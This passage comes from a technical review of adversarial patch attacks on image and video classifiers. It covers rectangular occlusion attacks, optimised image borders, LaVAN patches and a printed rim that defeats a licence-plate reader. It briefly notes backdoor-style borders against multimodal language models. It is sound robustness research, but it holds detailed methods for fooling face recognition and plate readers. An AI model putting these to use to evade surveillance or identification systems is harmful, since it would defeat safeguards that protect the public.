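Wu and colleagues used two shapes of similar area for each kind of image. On faces of 224 by 224 pixels, a 100-by-50 rectangle covers 5,000 of 50,176 pixels, or 10.0%, and a 70-by-70 square covers 9.8%. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a 7-by-7 square covers 49 of 1,024 pixels, or 4.8%, and a 10-by-5 rectangle covers 4.9%. The attacker on faces can change about 1.5 times the area available in the spectacle attack. The attacker on signs can change far fewer colour values, with only 147 in the square compared with 15,000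 in the 100-by-50 rectangle on faces.

The limit on the rectangle's pixel values is loose. In the face experiments, Wu and colleagues set ε to 127.5, half the maximum pixel value, which allows every value from 0 to 255 if the optimisation starts from mid-grey.

### Choosing the place

The most thorough method would run PGD at every possible position and keep the best result. With 50 steps at each of 1,936 positions, a single image would need 96,800 gradient calculations. Wu and colleagues call this too slow, so they first choose a position using a plain grey rectangle, then optimise the rectangle's pixels at that position.

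The exhaustive version of the search slides the grey rectangle, with all three colour values at 127.5, across the image. At each stop it runs the model once and records the loss, and at the end it keeps the position where the loss was highest:

s\* = the s that maximises L(f((1 − Mₛ)·x + Mₛ·127.5), y)

The attack saves time by moving the rectangle several pixels at a time. Wu and colleagues set this distance, the stride S, to 5 for faces and 2 for signs.

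Their faster version uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. It calculates the gradient of the loss once, on the unaltered image, and gives each candidate rectangle a score:

G(s) = sum over all pixel values i in the rectangle at s of (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

The search keeps the C highest-scoring positions (C is 30 for faces and 10 for signs), tries the grey rectangle only at those positions, and chooses the one with the highest loss. Scoring a rectangle takes only additions and multiplications, so the model doesn't have to run again until the shortlist is complete.

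Squared gradients are a reasonable score because they measure how much a small change could raise the loss. A change of l2 norm r inside the rectangle can raise it by at most about r·√G(s). But the PGD used to fill the rectangle moves every value by the same amount α, which should raise the loss by about α times the sum of the absolute gradients. The two measures can rank rectangles differently. A two-pixel rectangle with gradients of 0.4 and 0 has a higher sum of squares than one with gradients of 0.25 and 0.25 (0.16 against 0.125) but a lower sum of absolute values (0.4 against 0.5). Gradients also predict only the effect of small changes, whereas a rectangle replaces the pixels entirely. Testing the shortlisted positions with an actual grey rectangle corrects some of these errors, but it cannot recover a good position that missed the shortlist.

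### What each search costs

The published pseudocode tries N/S positions in each direction, where N is the image width in pixels and S is the stride. A 224-pixel face with a stride of 5 therefore needs about 44 × 44 = 1,936 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). Excluding positions where the rectangle would extend past the edge of the image leaves 961 for the 70-by-70 square and 875 for the 100-by-50 rectangle. The gradient search needs one gradient calculation and 30 forward passes.

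| | Exhaustive search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Place, 224-pixel face | 1,936 forward passes | 1 gradient and 30 forward passes |
| Place, 32-pixel sign | 256 forward passes | 1 gradient and 10 forward passes |
| Pixels, with 50 PGD steps | 50 gradients | 50 gradients |

A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, because it also requires a backward pass through every layer. By this estimate, a complete attack on a face takes the equivalent of 2,086 forward passes with the exhaustive search and 183 with the gradient search.

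The saving matters because Wu and colleagues wanted to use ROA in training, which requires computing a new rectangle each time an image is used. With 3,178 training faces, each used five times, the exhaustive search alone would take almost 31 million forward passes. The shortlist reduces that to about 477,000, plus 15,890 gradient computations.

In practice the difference is smaller. Li and Ji (2021) timed both versions in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, using 470 test faces and 50 optimisation steps. The exhaustive version took 249 seconds and the gradient version took 129. PGD without a position search took 108 seconds, so the exhaustive search added about 141 seconds and the gradient search about 21. Forward passes without a gradient evidently ran faster than the rough count assumes.

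### Filling the rectangle

Once the place is fixed, the attack runs the l-infinity version of PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. Wu and colleagues paired longer runs with smaller steps:

| Number of steps | Step size, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Steps from mid-grey to black or white |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 30 | 8 | 16 |
| 50 | 4 | 32 |

The last column assumes that the gradient keeps the same sign. In every setting, a pixel has enough steps to reach either extreme, so no setting restricts the range of colours. The longer runs let the attack adjust each pixel more finely and update it more often as its neighbours change.

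In Wu and colleagues' examples, a rectangle across the eyes or upper lip makes the model mistake one actor for another. A square on a 45 mph speed limit sign makes the model classify it as a 30 mph sign, and a square on a stop sign makes the model classify it as a yield sign.

### Is the best place for grey the best place for a pattern?

A grey rectangle raises the loss only by hiding something useful, such as an eye, while a rectangle with optimised pixels can also add misleading detail. Because the position search uses a grey rectangle, it measures only the effect of hiding part of the image.

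This invented example shows how the shortcut can go wrong. It has five possible positions on a face and a shortlist of two.

| Position | Gradient score G | Loss with grey rectangle | Loss after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Eyes | 1.8 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Nose | 2.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Mouth | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The exhaustive search selects the mouth, where a grey rectangle raises the loss most, and ends with a loss of 4.9. The gradient search shortlists the nose and eyes, tests both with grey, selects the eyes, and reaches 5.2. Neither selects the nose, which would have given 6.4. The exhaustive search is slower but doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, because it compares positions using only grey rectangles.

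One would expect a search with a plain rectangle to make its largest errors on the background. Covering an irrelevant patch of wall hides nothing, so the search would tend to overlook background positions that suit an optimised pattern. A digital experiment in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) supports this. It compared optimised patches with black patches, random noise and an unfamiliar road sign. On the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, while optimised ones worked. On the foreground, black patches sometimes succeeded and did better than noise or the unfamiliar sign, but optimised patches were still the most effective.

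Place and pattern also depend on each other, so the best position can't be chosen without considering the pattern that will go there. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied this on 1,000 face images. Patterns optimised near an eye came to look like a distorted eye, and patterns optimised near an eyebrow looked like an eyebrow. When Wei and colleagues moved a finished pattern around the face, it worked only close to its original position, and the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as the pattern moved away.

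### Moving the rectangle during the optimisation

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the position change while the pattern develops. Their attack starts with a random pattern at a random place. Each round then has two parts:

1. The attack takes one PGD step on the pixels.
2. It tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and makes the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises it, the patch stays put.

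The attack returns the version with the highest loss from any round. Testing all four directions takes four extra forward passes per round, which multiplies the number of forward passes by five, so a limit of 50 passes allows only 10 updates of the pixels. A variant that tests one random direction per round only doubles the number of passes.

The patches were 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of a 32-by-32 image, and could not touch the central 10-by-10 region. Rao and colleagues tested them digitally on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on 1,273 German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of all test images that the model got wrong, including those it got wrong without an attack.

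| Images and model | Random place | Optimised place |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial patches at random places | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Signs, ordinary model | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Signs, trained on patches of random noise | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Signs, trained on adversarial patches at random places | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The gain from optimising the place ranges from nothing to 10.7 percentage points. It is small partly because Rao and colleagues restarted every attack 33 times and counted the worst result for each image, so even the attack without position search tried up to 33 random places. With only three restarts and 50 steps, optimising the place raised the error of the CIFAR-10 model in the second row from 16.8% to 25.7%. Attacks that kept the patch near the top-left corner on every restart were far weaker, producing an error of only 12.5% on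 ordinary sign models, against 95.4% for random places.

These results show that searching for a place helps, but they don't show that moving the patch is better than ROA's grey rectangle, because Rao and colleagues did not compare the two. The patch in their method can also get stuck far from the best position. As Wei and colleagues point out, a pattern soon adapts to its surroundings, and a short move in any direction is then likely to make it less effective.

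*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides some indirect evidence of this. Its black-box attack proposes random changes, sometimes to the patch's position and sometimes to its pattern, and keeps those that help. Moves start large and become smaller. The attack was tested digitally on 500 ImageNet photographs with 20-by-20 patches, which cover 0.8% of the image. On one classifier, ResNet-50, it succeeded on 79.5% of images, compared with 82.2% for Rao and colleagues' method, which has full access to gradients. If short moves often leave a patch stuck, larger random jumps might explain how the black-box attack came so close with much less information. But on another classifier, VGG, the gradient method succeeded on 98.3% of images and the black-box attack on 87.8%, so the explanation does not hold everywhere.

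### How much ROA loses by choosing the place first

Li and Ji trained a neural network, called a generator, to take an image and output both a pattern and a position for a patch. Whole-pixel positions have no gradient, so they allowed fractional positions and blended the neighbouring pixel values. The loss then changes smoothly as the patch moves, so training can improve the position and pattern together.

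The next table shows the percentage of untargeted digital attacks that succeeded on the test faces. The last column gives results for the same kind of generator with random positions.

| Area covered | ROA, gradient search | ROA, exhaustive search | Place and pattern together | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.5 | 38.3 | 46.3 | 35.4 |
| 2% | 62.3 | 64.5 | 76.4 | 58.8 |
| 5% | 84.2 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 82.7 |
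| 10% | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 96.5 |

For small patches, choosing the place and pattern together works better, by 8 points at 1% and 12 points at 2%. At 10%, the size that Wu and colleagues used on faces, the advantage disappears. The shortcut of choosing the place first is sensible for the rectangles it was designed for, at least against an ordinary model, but it is a poor way to test how small a patch can be and still work. On traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, the joint method's advantage over exhaustive ROA never exceeded 2.5 points.

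The generator also produces its patterns differently from PGD, so the position might not explain the whole gain. But the generator did worse than ROA at every size when positions were random, which suggests that its patterns were not stronger in themselves. The gradient search was always within about two points of the exhaustive search, so Wu and colleagues lost little by using a shortlist.

Once trained, the generator attacked all 470 faces in 2.76 seconds, about 47 times faster than ROA with the gradient search. That time excludes training, which takes 30 passes over the training images and has to be repeated for each new target model.

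Some later attacks still choose the place first. *IAP* (2025), for example, does so for patches designed to escape notice, but it scores positions partly by how visible a change there would be.

### Better places or better guesses

Another way to measure how much position matters is to keep the pattern fixed and try it across the whole image. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) digitally placed ready-made patches on ImageNet photographs at every second pixel in each direction. They calculated success rates using only images that the model labelled correctly without a patch.

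A 50-by-50-pixel patch, about 5% of the image, fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random. For 84% of images, at least one position worked. When Kimhi and colleagues shrank the patch to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, at least one position still worked for 69%. The 84% and 69% figures are high partly because an attacker with thousands of tries per image will find a weak spot in many of them.

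Guessing a good position without trying the patch on the model is much harder. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network to mark which pixels belong to an object, then put the patch where it covered the most object pixels. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, still far below 84%. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports an even smaller, statistically insignificant benefit from placing patches on the regions that most influence the model's answer. Using the same kind of position during optimisation and testing mattered more.

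This is a good argument for the last step of ROA's gradient search. Gradients alone provide another guess about where the model is vulnerable, and Wu and colleagues use them only to decide which positions to test.

### What the rectangle leaves out

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real occlusions need not be rectangular or have a fixed size. A single upright rectangle cannot reproduce spectacles, which form two thin loops joined by a bridge, or the separate stickers used in the best-known stop sign attack. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker can gain from more freedom of shape. Their black-box attack draws many thin rectangles at any angle, each in one plain colour, then redraws them one at a time to improve the result. In digital tests on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 98.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs with a nominal coverage of 2%, or about 21 strokes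 of 24 by 2 pixels if none overlap. The 2% is an average over a batch of images, not a limit for each one. The result still shows that an attacker who can arrange many shapes hardly needs detailed patterns.

The fixed size is also a simplification, since an attacker would normally prefer the smallest patch that works. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) search over position, pattern and size together, and enlarge the patch only when the attack stops making progress. They attack object detectors, so their results are hard to compare with ROA's.

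ROA also allows positions that no sticker could occupy, such as partly on a sign and partly on the sky behind it, or over somebody's eyes. The attacker could easily restrict both searches by leaving forbidden positions off the list, which would also make them faster. Wei and colleagues do something similar on faces, excluding positions over the eyes, nose and other key features to avoid interfering with software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Printing also raises problems with colour, blur and viewing angle, which ROA does not address.

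A more basic difficulty is that a rectangle may hide the part of the image needed to classify it. Wu and colleagues admit that their rectangles over the eyes and upper lip also make faces harder for people to recognise. If a sticker covers the only digit that distinguishes two speed limits, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the effect of the adversarial pattern. Rao and colleagues found that covering the centre of an image significantly reduced accuracy even without an adversarial pattern, so they kept the centre clear.

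Another remedy is to use a grey patch as a control. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026) does this for models that locate people in images, and counts only images on which the model still succeeds with a grey patch in place. Suppose that grey patches defeat a model on 20 of 100 images, and adversarial patches defeat it on the same 20 and 50 more. The ordinary success rate is 70%, which includes the 20 failures that a grey patch also causes. Subtracting them gives 50%, which is too low because the total still includes those 20 images, where the pattern's effect can't be tested. The controlled rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. ROA could adopt this measure with almost no extra computation, since its position search already tests a grey rectangle where the pattern will go.

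### ROA in later evaluations

Researchers have occasionally used ROA to test defences other than the one Wu and colleagues built on it. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) tested models against ROA as well as white-box and black-box attacks on the whole image. The models had to resist attacks and also recognise when an object belonged to none of the known classes.

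Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 tend to use attacks other than ROA. Gupta and colleagues compare their strokes with three black-box patch attacks, including the one by Croce and colleagues, but not with ROA. Kimhi and colleagues use ready-made universal patches. *PatchBlock* (2026), which describes a defence for small devices, reports image-classification tests against the patch by Brown and colleagues and LaVAN, a patch attack from 2018. ROA may have lost some of its appeal as a test because, at the size usually used on faces, it makes an ordinary model misclassify almost every image, which leaves little room to show that a newer attack is stronger.

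The attack is still used mainly as Wu and colleagues intended, to produce training examples for more robust models. Wu and colleagues also offer models trained this way on two standard small-image datasets, as baselines for other researchers' defences against patches.

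## Adversarial framing: a border around an untouched image

ROA hides part of every picture it attacks and needs a new rectangle for each one. Adversarial framing (AF) avoids both drawbacks with one border computed in advance. Żołna and colleagues tested it only in digital simulation.

### Training the border

A border W pixels wide around an image of h by w pixels contains

(h + 2W)(w + 2W) − hw = 2W(h + w + 2W)

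pixels. For a 224-by-224 image, W = 1 gives 2 × 450 = 900 pixels, or 1.8% of the enlarged image. W = 2 gives 4 × 452 = 1,808 pixels (3.5%), and W = 4 gives 8 × 456 = 3,648 pixels (6.8%). With three colours per pixel, the attack has between 2,700 and 10,944 values to choose. A border of fixed width takes up a smaller share of a larger picture. Around a 448-by-448 image, four pixels on each side come to only 3.5%.

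The attack starts with a random number v for each colour value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The sigmoid function then turns v into a colour intensity:

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

A v of 0 becomes an intensity of 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The curve flattens towards both ends, so the same small change in v moves an intensity of 0.5 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99. Colours near an extreme therefore tend to stay there.

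Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of 32 images and surround each one with the current border.
2. Run the classifier and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels.
3. Calculate the gradient and change the numbers behind the border so that this average falls.

As a formula, the attack solves

minimise over v: average over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ surrounded by σ(v))

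where yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. Lowering this logarithm is the same as raising the cross-entropy loss, so AF is the mask formula averaged over a whole dataset.

Żołna and colleagues made five passes through the training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number it optimises, and cut its learning rate by a factor of ten every two passes. With about 1.28 million training images, five passes come to roughly 200,000 updates. By the estimate in the previous section, ROA with the gradient search would need the same amount of computation to attack about 105,000 images. But AF does all of this computation in advance, and can then attack another image just by pasting the border around it.

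### Results on ImageNet

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's full validation set, which Żołna and colleagues did not use to train the border. Without a border, the accuracy was 76.13%. For comparison, they tried borders of random colours and plain black borders.

| Width W | Share of enlarged image | Random colours | Black | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 70.13% | 72.99% | 10.53% |
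| 2 | 3.5% | 67.63% | 72.90% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 68.36% | 72.39% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 67.25% | 72.34% | 0.10% |

Any border reduces accuracy somewhat, by up to 3.8 percentage points if it is black and up to 8.9 if it is random. Most of the attack's effect comes from optimising the pattern, which reduces accuracy by 65.6 points at a width of one pixel and 75.7 at two. Wider borders add little because almost no accuracy is left to remove.

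These accuracies cover all images, including those that ResNet-50 misclassifies without an attack. The attack succeeds on at least (76.13 − 10.53) / 76.13, or 86.2%, of the images that ResNet-50 originally classified correctly at W = 1, and on at least 99.4% of them at W = 2.

### The maypole

Although the attack in these tests was untargeted, ResNet-50 usually labelled the bordered images "maypole", even when Żołna and colleagues retrained the border from scratch. They suggest that a maypole's bright colours make it easy for a border to imitate, but they did not test this.

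The loss function may explain why a single label comes to dominate. Each update lowers the score of an image's correct label and raises the score of every other label in proportion to its current probability. The correct labels in a batch of 32 images are mostly different, so the updates don't consistently lower any one label. But if the predictions for several images are already shifting towards "maypole", those images all change the border in the same direction, and predictions for the next batch shift further. A small early advantage for a colourful class could grow this way until it dominates.

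The lowest accuracy in the table is consistent with the frame making the model label every image a maypole. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class, so the model would classify only the 50 maypole images correctly, for an accuracy of 0.1%.

Żołna and colleagues tested whether AF works only because ResNet-50 is prone to predicting "maypole", which might be simple to fix. They chose eight other target labels at random and trained a four-pixel border for each. Between 99.15% and 99.98% of images received the target label, with an average of 99.66%. Eight labels out of 1,000 is a small sample, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on one unusual class.

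Żołna and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see which parts of the picture influenced the model. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by how strongly each one affects a label's score, then adds them into a heatmap. The heatmaps highlighted the main object on ordinary images and the edges on bordered ones, but only a few examples are shown. Grad-CAM is also normally applied to the last convolutional layer, where ResNet-50 has one value for roughly every 32 pixels in each direction, so a heatmap cannot separate a three-pixel border from the strip of picture beside it.

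### Comparison with LaVAN

Żołna and colleagues compared AF with a patch that covers about the same share of the image. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, placed a 42-by-42-pixel square on 299-by-299-pixel images, usually near a corner to avoid the main object. They aimed to study classifiers' blind spots and did not attempt a physical attack.

Karmon and colleagues' method works on the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. It raises the score of the target label and lowers the score of the label that currently scores highest. Patches made for one image and one position were so fragile that moving one by a single pixel brought back the original label. To make reusable patches, they picked a random image and position at every step and stopped when the target label had reached a probability of 0.9 for 30 steps in a row.

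Karmon and colleagues made reusable patches for 14 target labels and tested each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. With valid colours, the patches produced the target label in 74.1% of cases and some wrong label in 78.9%. The target label reached 90% confidence in only 28.3% of cases. They also let the patches take values outside the range of an image file. This raised the two success rates to 89% and 100%, but nobody could save or print such a patch.

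| | AF, W = 1 | LaVAN, valid colours |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
| Pixels changed | 900 of 51,076 (1.8%) | 1,764 of 89,401 (2.0%) |
| Images used to make the pattern | About 1.28 million | 100 |
| Position during training | Always at the edge | Random |
| Goal of the optimisation | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
| Images given a wrong label | At least 86.2% of those first labelled correctly | 78.9% |

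AF has the higher rate in the last row, and Żołna and colleagues conclude that it seems to do more damage per changed pixel. But the test conditions favoured AF. LaVAN's patches were made for the harder task of producing a particular label, so their 78.9% is not the best that a square could do. They also had to work at many positions and were trained on far fewer images.

The targeted results don't show which shape is more effective either. AF averages 99.66% against LaVAN's 74.1%, but its four-pixel border takes up more than three times as much of the image. The shapes also differ in more than area. A square can hold a small picture, and many of LaVAN's patches contain recognisable fur or eyes. A one-pixel border has no room for that, but it runs along all four sides and hides none of the image. To compare them fairly, someone would have to optimise both shapes on the same model and images,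 with the same goal and number of pixels.

The two papers used methods that measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to differ on whether a network's response reveals the pattern's location. The Grad-CAM heatmaps show where the evidence for a label comes from. Karmon and colleagues measured which changes would most easily restore the correct label. They calculated how every pixel would have to change, then located the 42-by-42 area with the largest changes. For valid colours, that area overlapped the patch in only 0.6% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the measure. An area chosen at random would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so the network's gradients were a very poor guide to the patch's location. The largest changes can fall elsewhere because strengthening the real object can restore the correct label without touching the patch. A defender looking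 for a crafted pattern therefore can't assume that both methods will point to it.

### What resizing does to a border

Adding a border enlarges the image, and some classifiers accept only one input size. Żołna and colleagues therefore tried three other ways of applying AF to the ImageNet classifier, all digital. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy.

| Procedure | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
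|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the border, keep the larger size | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Shrink the picture, then add the border | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Cover the picture's outermost pixels | 43.78% | 3.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Add the border, then shrink everything | 56.12% | 20.00% | 5.32% | 1.19% |

The last row is the most informative about cameras, because a camera also resamples the border and picture together. At W = 1, the image shrinks from 226 to 224 pixels, less than 1%, yet accuracy rises from 10.53% to 56.12%. Żołna and colleagues attribute the attack's loss of strength to the border mixing with neighbouring pixels.

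Linear interpolation, a common way to resize images, blends the one-pixel border mostly with itself, and the outermost row of the smaller image still takes over 99% of its colour from the border. But because 226 old pixels don't line up with 224 new ones, each new pixel about a quarter of the way along each side is an even blend of two old ones. A pattern that alternated there between intensities of 0.1 and 0.9 becomes a uniform 0.5. A four-pixel border loses fine detail in the same way, but it probably has enough pixels for the attack to keep working, since accuracy only recovers to 1.19%.

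This test somewhat understates what an attacker could do, because Żołna and colleagues used a border they had trained without resizing. Training with resizing would probably have produced a stronger one. They did train a separate border for the second row of the table, and reused it for the third. At W = 1, moving that border from a slightly shrunken picture to a full-sized one with its edge covered weakened the attack by almost ten points, another sign that the thinnest borders are finely tuned.

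Shrinking the picture first weakens the attack, even when the border is trained for exactly that procedure. Accuracy is then 33.87% instead of 10.53%. The structure of ResNet-50 might explain the difference, which seems too large to come from the border having 892 pixels instead of 900. The network halves the height and width of its input five times, rounding up, which takes 224 pixels to 7 but 226 pixels to 8. The larger image therefore gives 64 final positions instead of 49, and the extra 15 lie along the bottom and right edges, close to the border. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, part of AF's strength at W = 1 comes from enlarging the input.

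These results favor an attacker who uploads pictures. Someone could add a 20-pixel border around an image of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels, and the border would be four pixels wide after the site shrank the result to 224 by 224. Cropping threatens the attack more than shrinking does. A common way to prepare an image for a classifier is to resize it to 256 pixels and keep the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from every side, including a four-pixel border. Żołna and colleagues added their borders after this stage.

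The table is only indirect evidence about printed borders, because the experiment did not include perspective, lighting or printing errors. It suggests that a one-pixel border is unlikely to survive a camera's resampling, while a four-pixel border might.

### Printed rims and edges

The closest physical test used a printed rim around a car's license plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked fast-alpr, an open-source program that finds a plate in a photograph and then reads its characters. They mounted the rim behind the plate, so every character stayed visible. AF also leaves the content intact, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy did so for a legal reason. Texas law forbids stickers and coatings that interfere with a plate's readability, and they argue that a rim outside the plate is allowed.

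They needed most of the techniques for printed patterns that AF leaves out. They labelled the plate's corners in 300 photographs of one car, used 240 of them for the optimisation, and warped the rim into each with a homography. They also added a total variation penalty. In digital tests, leaving out either the penalty or the homography roughly doubled the number of plates the program read correctly. The penalty probably mattered so much because they fitted 393,216 colour values to only 240 photographs, whereas AF fits at most 10,944 values to more than a million images.

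Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured how far the rim reduced the number of correct readings compared with the same car without it:

| Test | Reduction in correct readings |
|---|---|
| Rim inserted digitally | 72.5% |
| Printed rim, all photographs | 49.2% |
| Printed rim, full sunlight | 60.0% |

A second printed rim, designed to make the program read one particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of photographs. At night with a camera flash, the first rim increased correct readings by 35%. The plate reflects the flash more strongly than the paper does, so the characters stood out. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also suspect the rim helped the program locate the plate, because they had optimised it partly to make the program draw its detection box around the whole rim.

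This is good evidence that a pattern can work from outside the object it protects, at least for one car and a program whose weights the attacker knows. It is weaker evidence for thin borders. In the optimisation, the rim's outer edges were 1.6 times the plate's length and height, so the rim made up 61% of the combined area, about nine times the share of AF's widest border. The final pattern also consisted of large, letter-like shapes rather than the fine detail that a digital border can use.

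Printed edge patches on traffic signs are much thinner. In *The Outline of Deception*, the width of the ring along a sign's edge was 4% of the image's shorter side, or about five pixels in a 128-pixel input, and the ring covered less than 10% of the image on average. The researchers photographed the printed signs from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and at 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the model used to make the patterns and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. These rates may be inflated, because the researchers printed examples from the set that had transferred best to other models in digital tests.

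A search for printed picture frames tested with a camera found none.

Borders also work on models that answer questions about images. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found in digital simulations that a universal six-pixel border generally controlled such a model better than corner patches or faint changes to the whole image, and that it survived cropping and resizing. A search found no attacks from 2025 or 2026 that put a closed border around a vision-language model's input. The closest is *InfraQR* (Li, 2026), which misleads models for infrared images with patches modelled on QR codes, placed at the edge instead of over the object. Physical attacks on vision-language models can also work without a border. *CIAplates* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026) fooled the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and two plate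 readers by displaying patterns on digital number plates, changing less than 6.2% of the plate's area.

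## Rectangles and borders on every frame of a video

A video classifier takes many frames as one input, so an attacker must decide what the pattern does over time as well as where it goes. The pattern can stay the same in every frame, follow a moving object, or change completely from one frame to the next. Żołna and colleagues put one constant border around every frame of a clip. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, let both a rectangle and a border change throughout the video. Both teams tested their attacks only in digital simulation.

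### One constant border

Żołna and colleagues used UCF-101, which has 13,320 videos, each showing one of 101 human actions. They attacked a 3D ResNeXt-101 from Hara and colleagues, which classifies clips of 16 video frames at 112 by 112 pixels. They computed the border as they did for images, except that each update changed it in all 16 video frames at once. They made 60 passes through the training videos in batches of 32. If each pass used one clip per video, that comes to fewer than 25,000 updates, compared with roughly 200,000 on ImageNet.

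Without a border, the network labelled 85.95% of the validation set correctly. The table shows its accuracy with borders of random colours, plain black borders and AF.

| Width W | Border pixels per video frame | Share of enlarged video frame | Random colours | Black | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 452 | 3.5% | 82.57% | 84.94% | 65.77% |
| 2 | 912 | 6.8% | 80.53% | 84.73% | 22.12% |
| 3 | 1,380 | 9.9% | 81.11% | 84.75% | 9.45% |
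| 4 | 1,856 | 12.9% | 79.74% | 84.59% | 2.05% |

A black border lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and a random one by at most 6.2, so the optimised colours cause most of the drop under AF. Among videos that the network first labelled correctly, AF succeeds on at least 23.5% at W = 1, 74.3% at W = 2, 89.0% at W = 3 and 97.6% at W = 4. Wider borders could add little, since a network that gave every video the same label would still be right about 1% of the time with 101 actions.

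Żołna and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on UCF-101, but the targeted success rates in the previous section are for ImageNet only.

The border is the same on every frame, so it appears in every clip that a classifier might cut from a long video. Averaging scores over the clips therefore protects much less against the border than against a pattern that appears in only one clip.

### Equal widths, unequal areas

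These results are not directly comparable with those on ImageNet at the same border width, because the border takes up about twice the share of a video frame that it takes up of an image. UCF-101's video frames are half as wide and half as high as the ImageNet images. A one-pixel border makes up 452 of the 12,996 pixels in an enlarged video frame, or 3.5%, compared with 1.8% of an enlarged image.

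The next table compares the two experiments by width, area and the number of colour values the attacker can choose. A constant border uses the same set of colours on every video frame.

| Basis of comparison | ImageNet border | Accuracy left | UCF-101 border | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width | W = 1 | 10.53% | W = 1 | 65.77% |
| Same share, 3.5% | W = 2 | 0.44% | W = 1 | 65.77% |
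| Same share, 6.8% | W = 4 | 0.10% | W = 2 | 22.12% |
| 2,700 and 2,736 colour values | W = 1 | 10.53% | W = 2 | 22.12% |
| 5,424 and 5,568 colour values | W = 2 | 0.44% | W = 4 | 2.05% |

The video network looks far more robust than the image network when the attacks cover equal areas, but the gap is much smaller when they use nearly equal numbers of colour values. The experiments also differ in their networks, training data and number of labels, so the comparison doesn't show that video itself makes the attack harder. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including many similar dog breeds, so a small change may be enough to produce a wrong answer. UCF-101 has fewer labels, and most of its actions are easier to tell apart.

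The small input also affects how thin the border looks to a viewer. If a site shrinks a 1,080 by 1,080 pixel video for a network with 112-pixel inputs, the border must start about 39 pixels wide to end up four pixels wide. That is twice the width needed for a 224-pixel image classifier. Viewers would easily see the border, though it would still leave the whole picture visible.

### What a constant pattern gives up

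Keeping the border the same in every frame makes it less distracting and, as Żołna and colleagues point out, avoids flicker. But it also weakens the attack, because when one colour value appears in several frames, its gradient is the sum of the gradients in each of them, so effects in opposite directions cancel.

This example uses invented gradients for a single border value in a four-frame video clip. The attacker takes one step of size 8.

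| | Video frame 1 | Video frame 2 | Video frame 3 | Video frame 4 | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.02 | |
| Step if the value may change over time | +8 | −8 | +8 | −8 | 1.12 |
| Step if the value must stay constant | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | 0.32 |

The constant value achieves less than a third of the predicted rise because it helps the attacker in two video frames and hinders the attacker in the other two. If all four gradients had the same sign, keeping the value constant would not reduce the rise.

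A constant border also can't imitate movement, and some filters in a 3D network may respond only to change. For example, a filter with weights of −1, 0 and +1 over three video frames subtracts the first frame from the third, so its output is zero wherever the pixels stay the same. A constant border can therefore affect the network only through filters that respond to still content.

### Forty rectangles at random places

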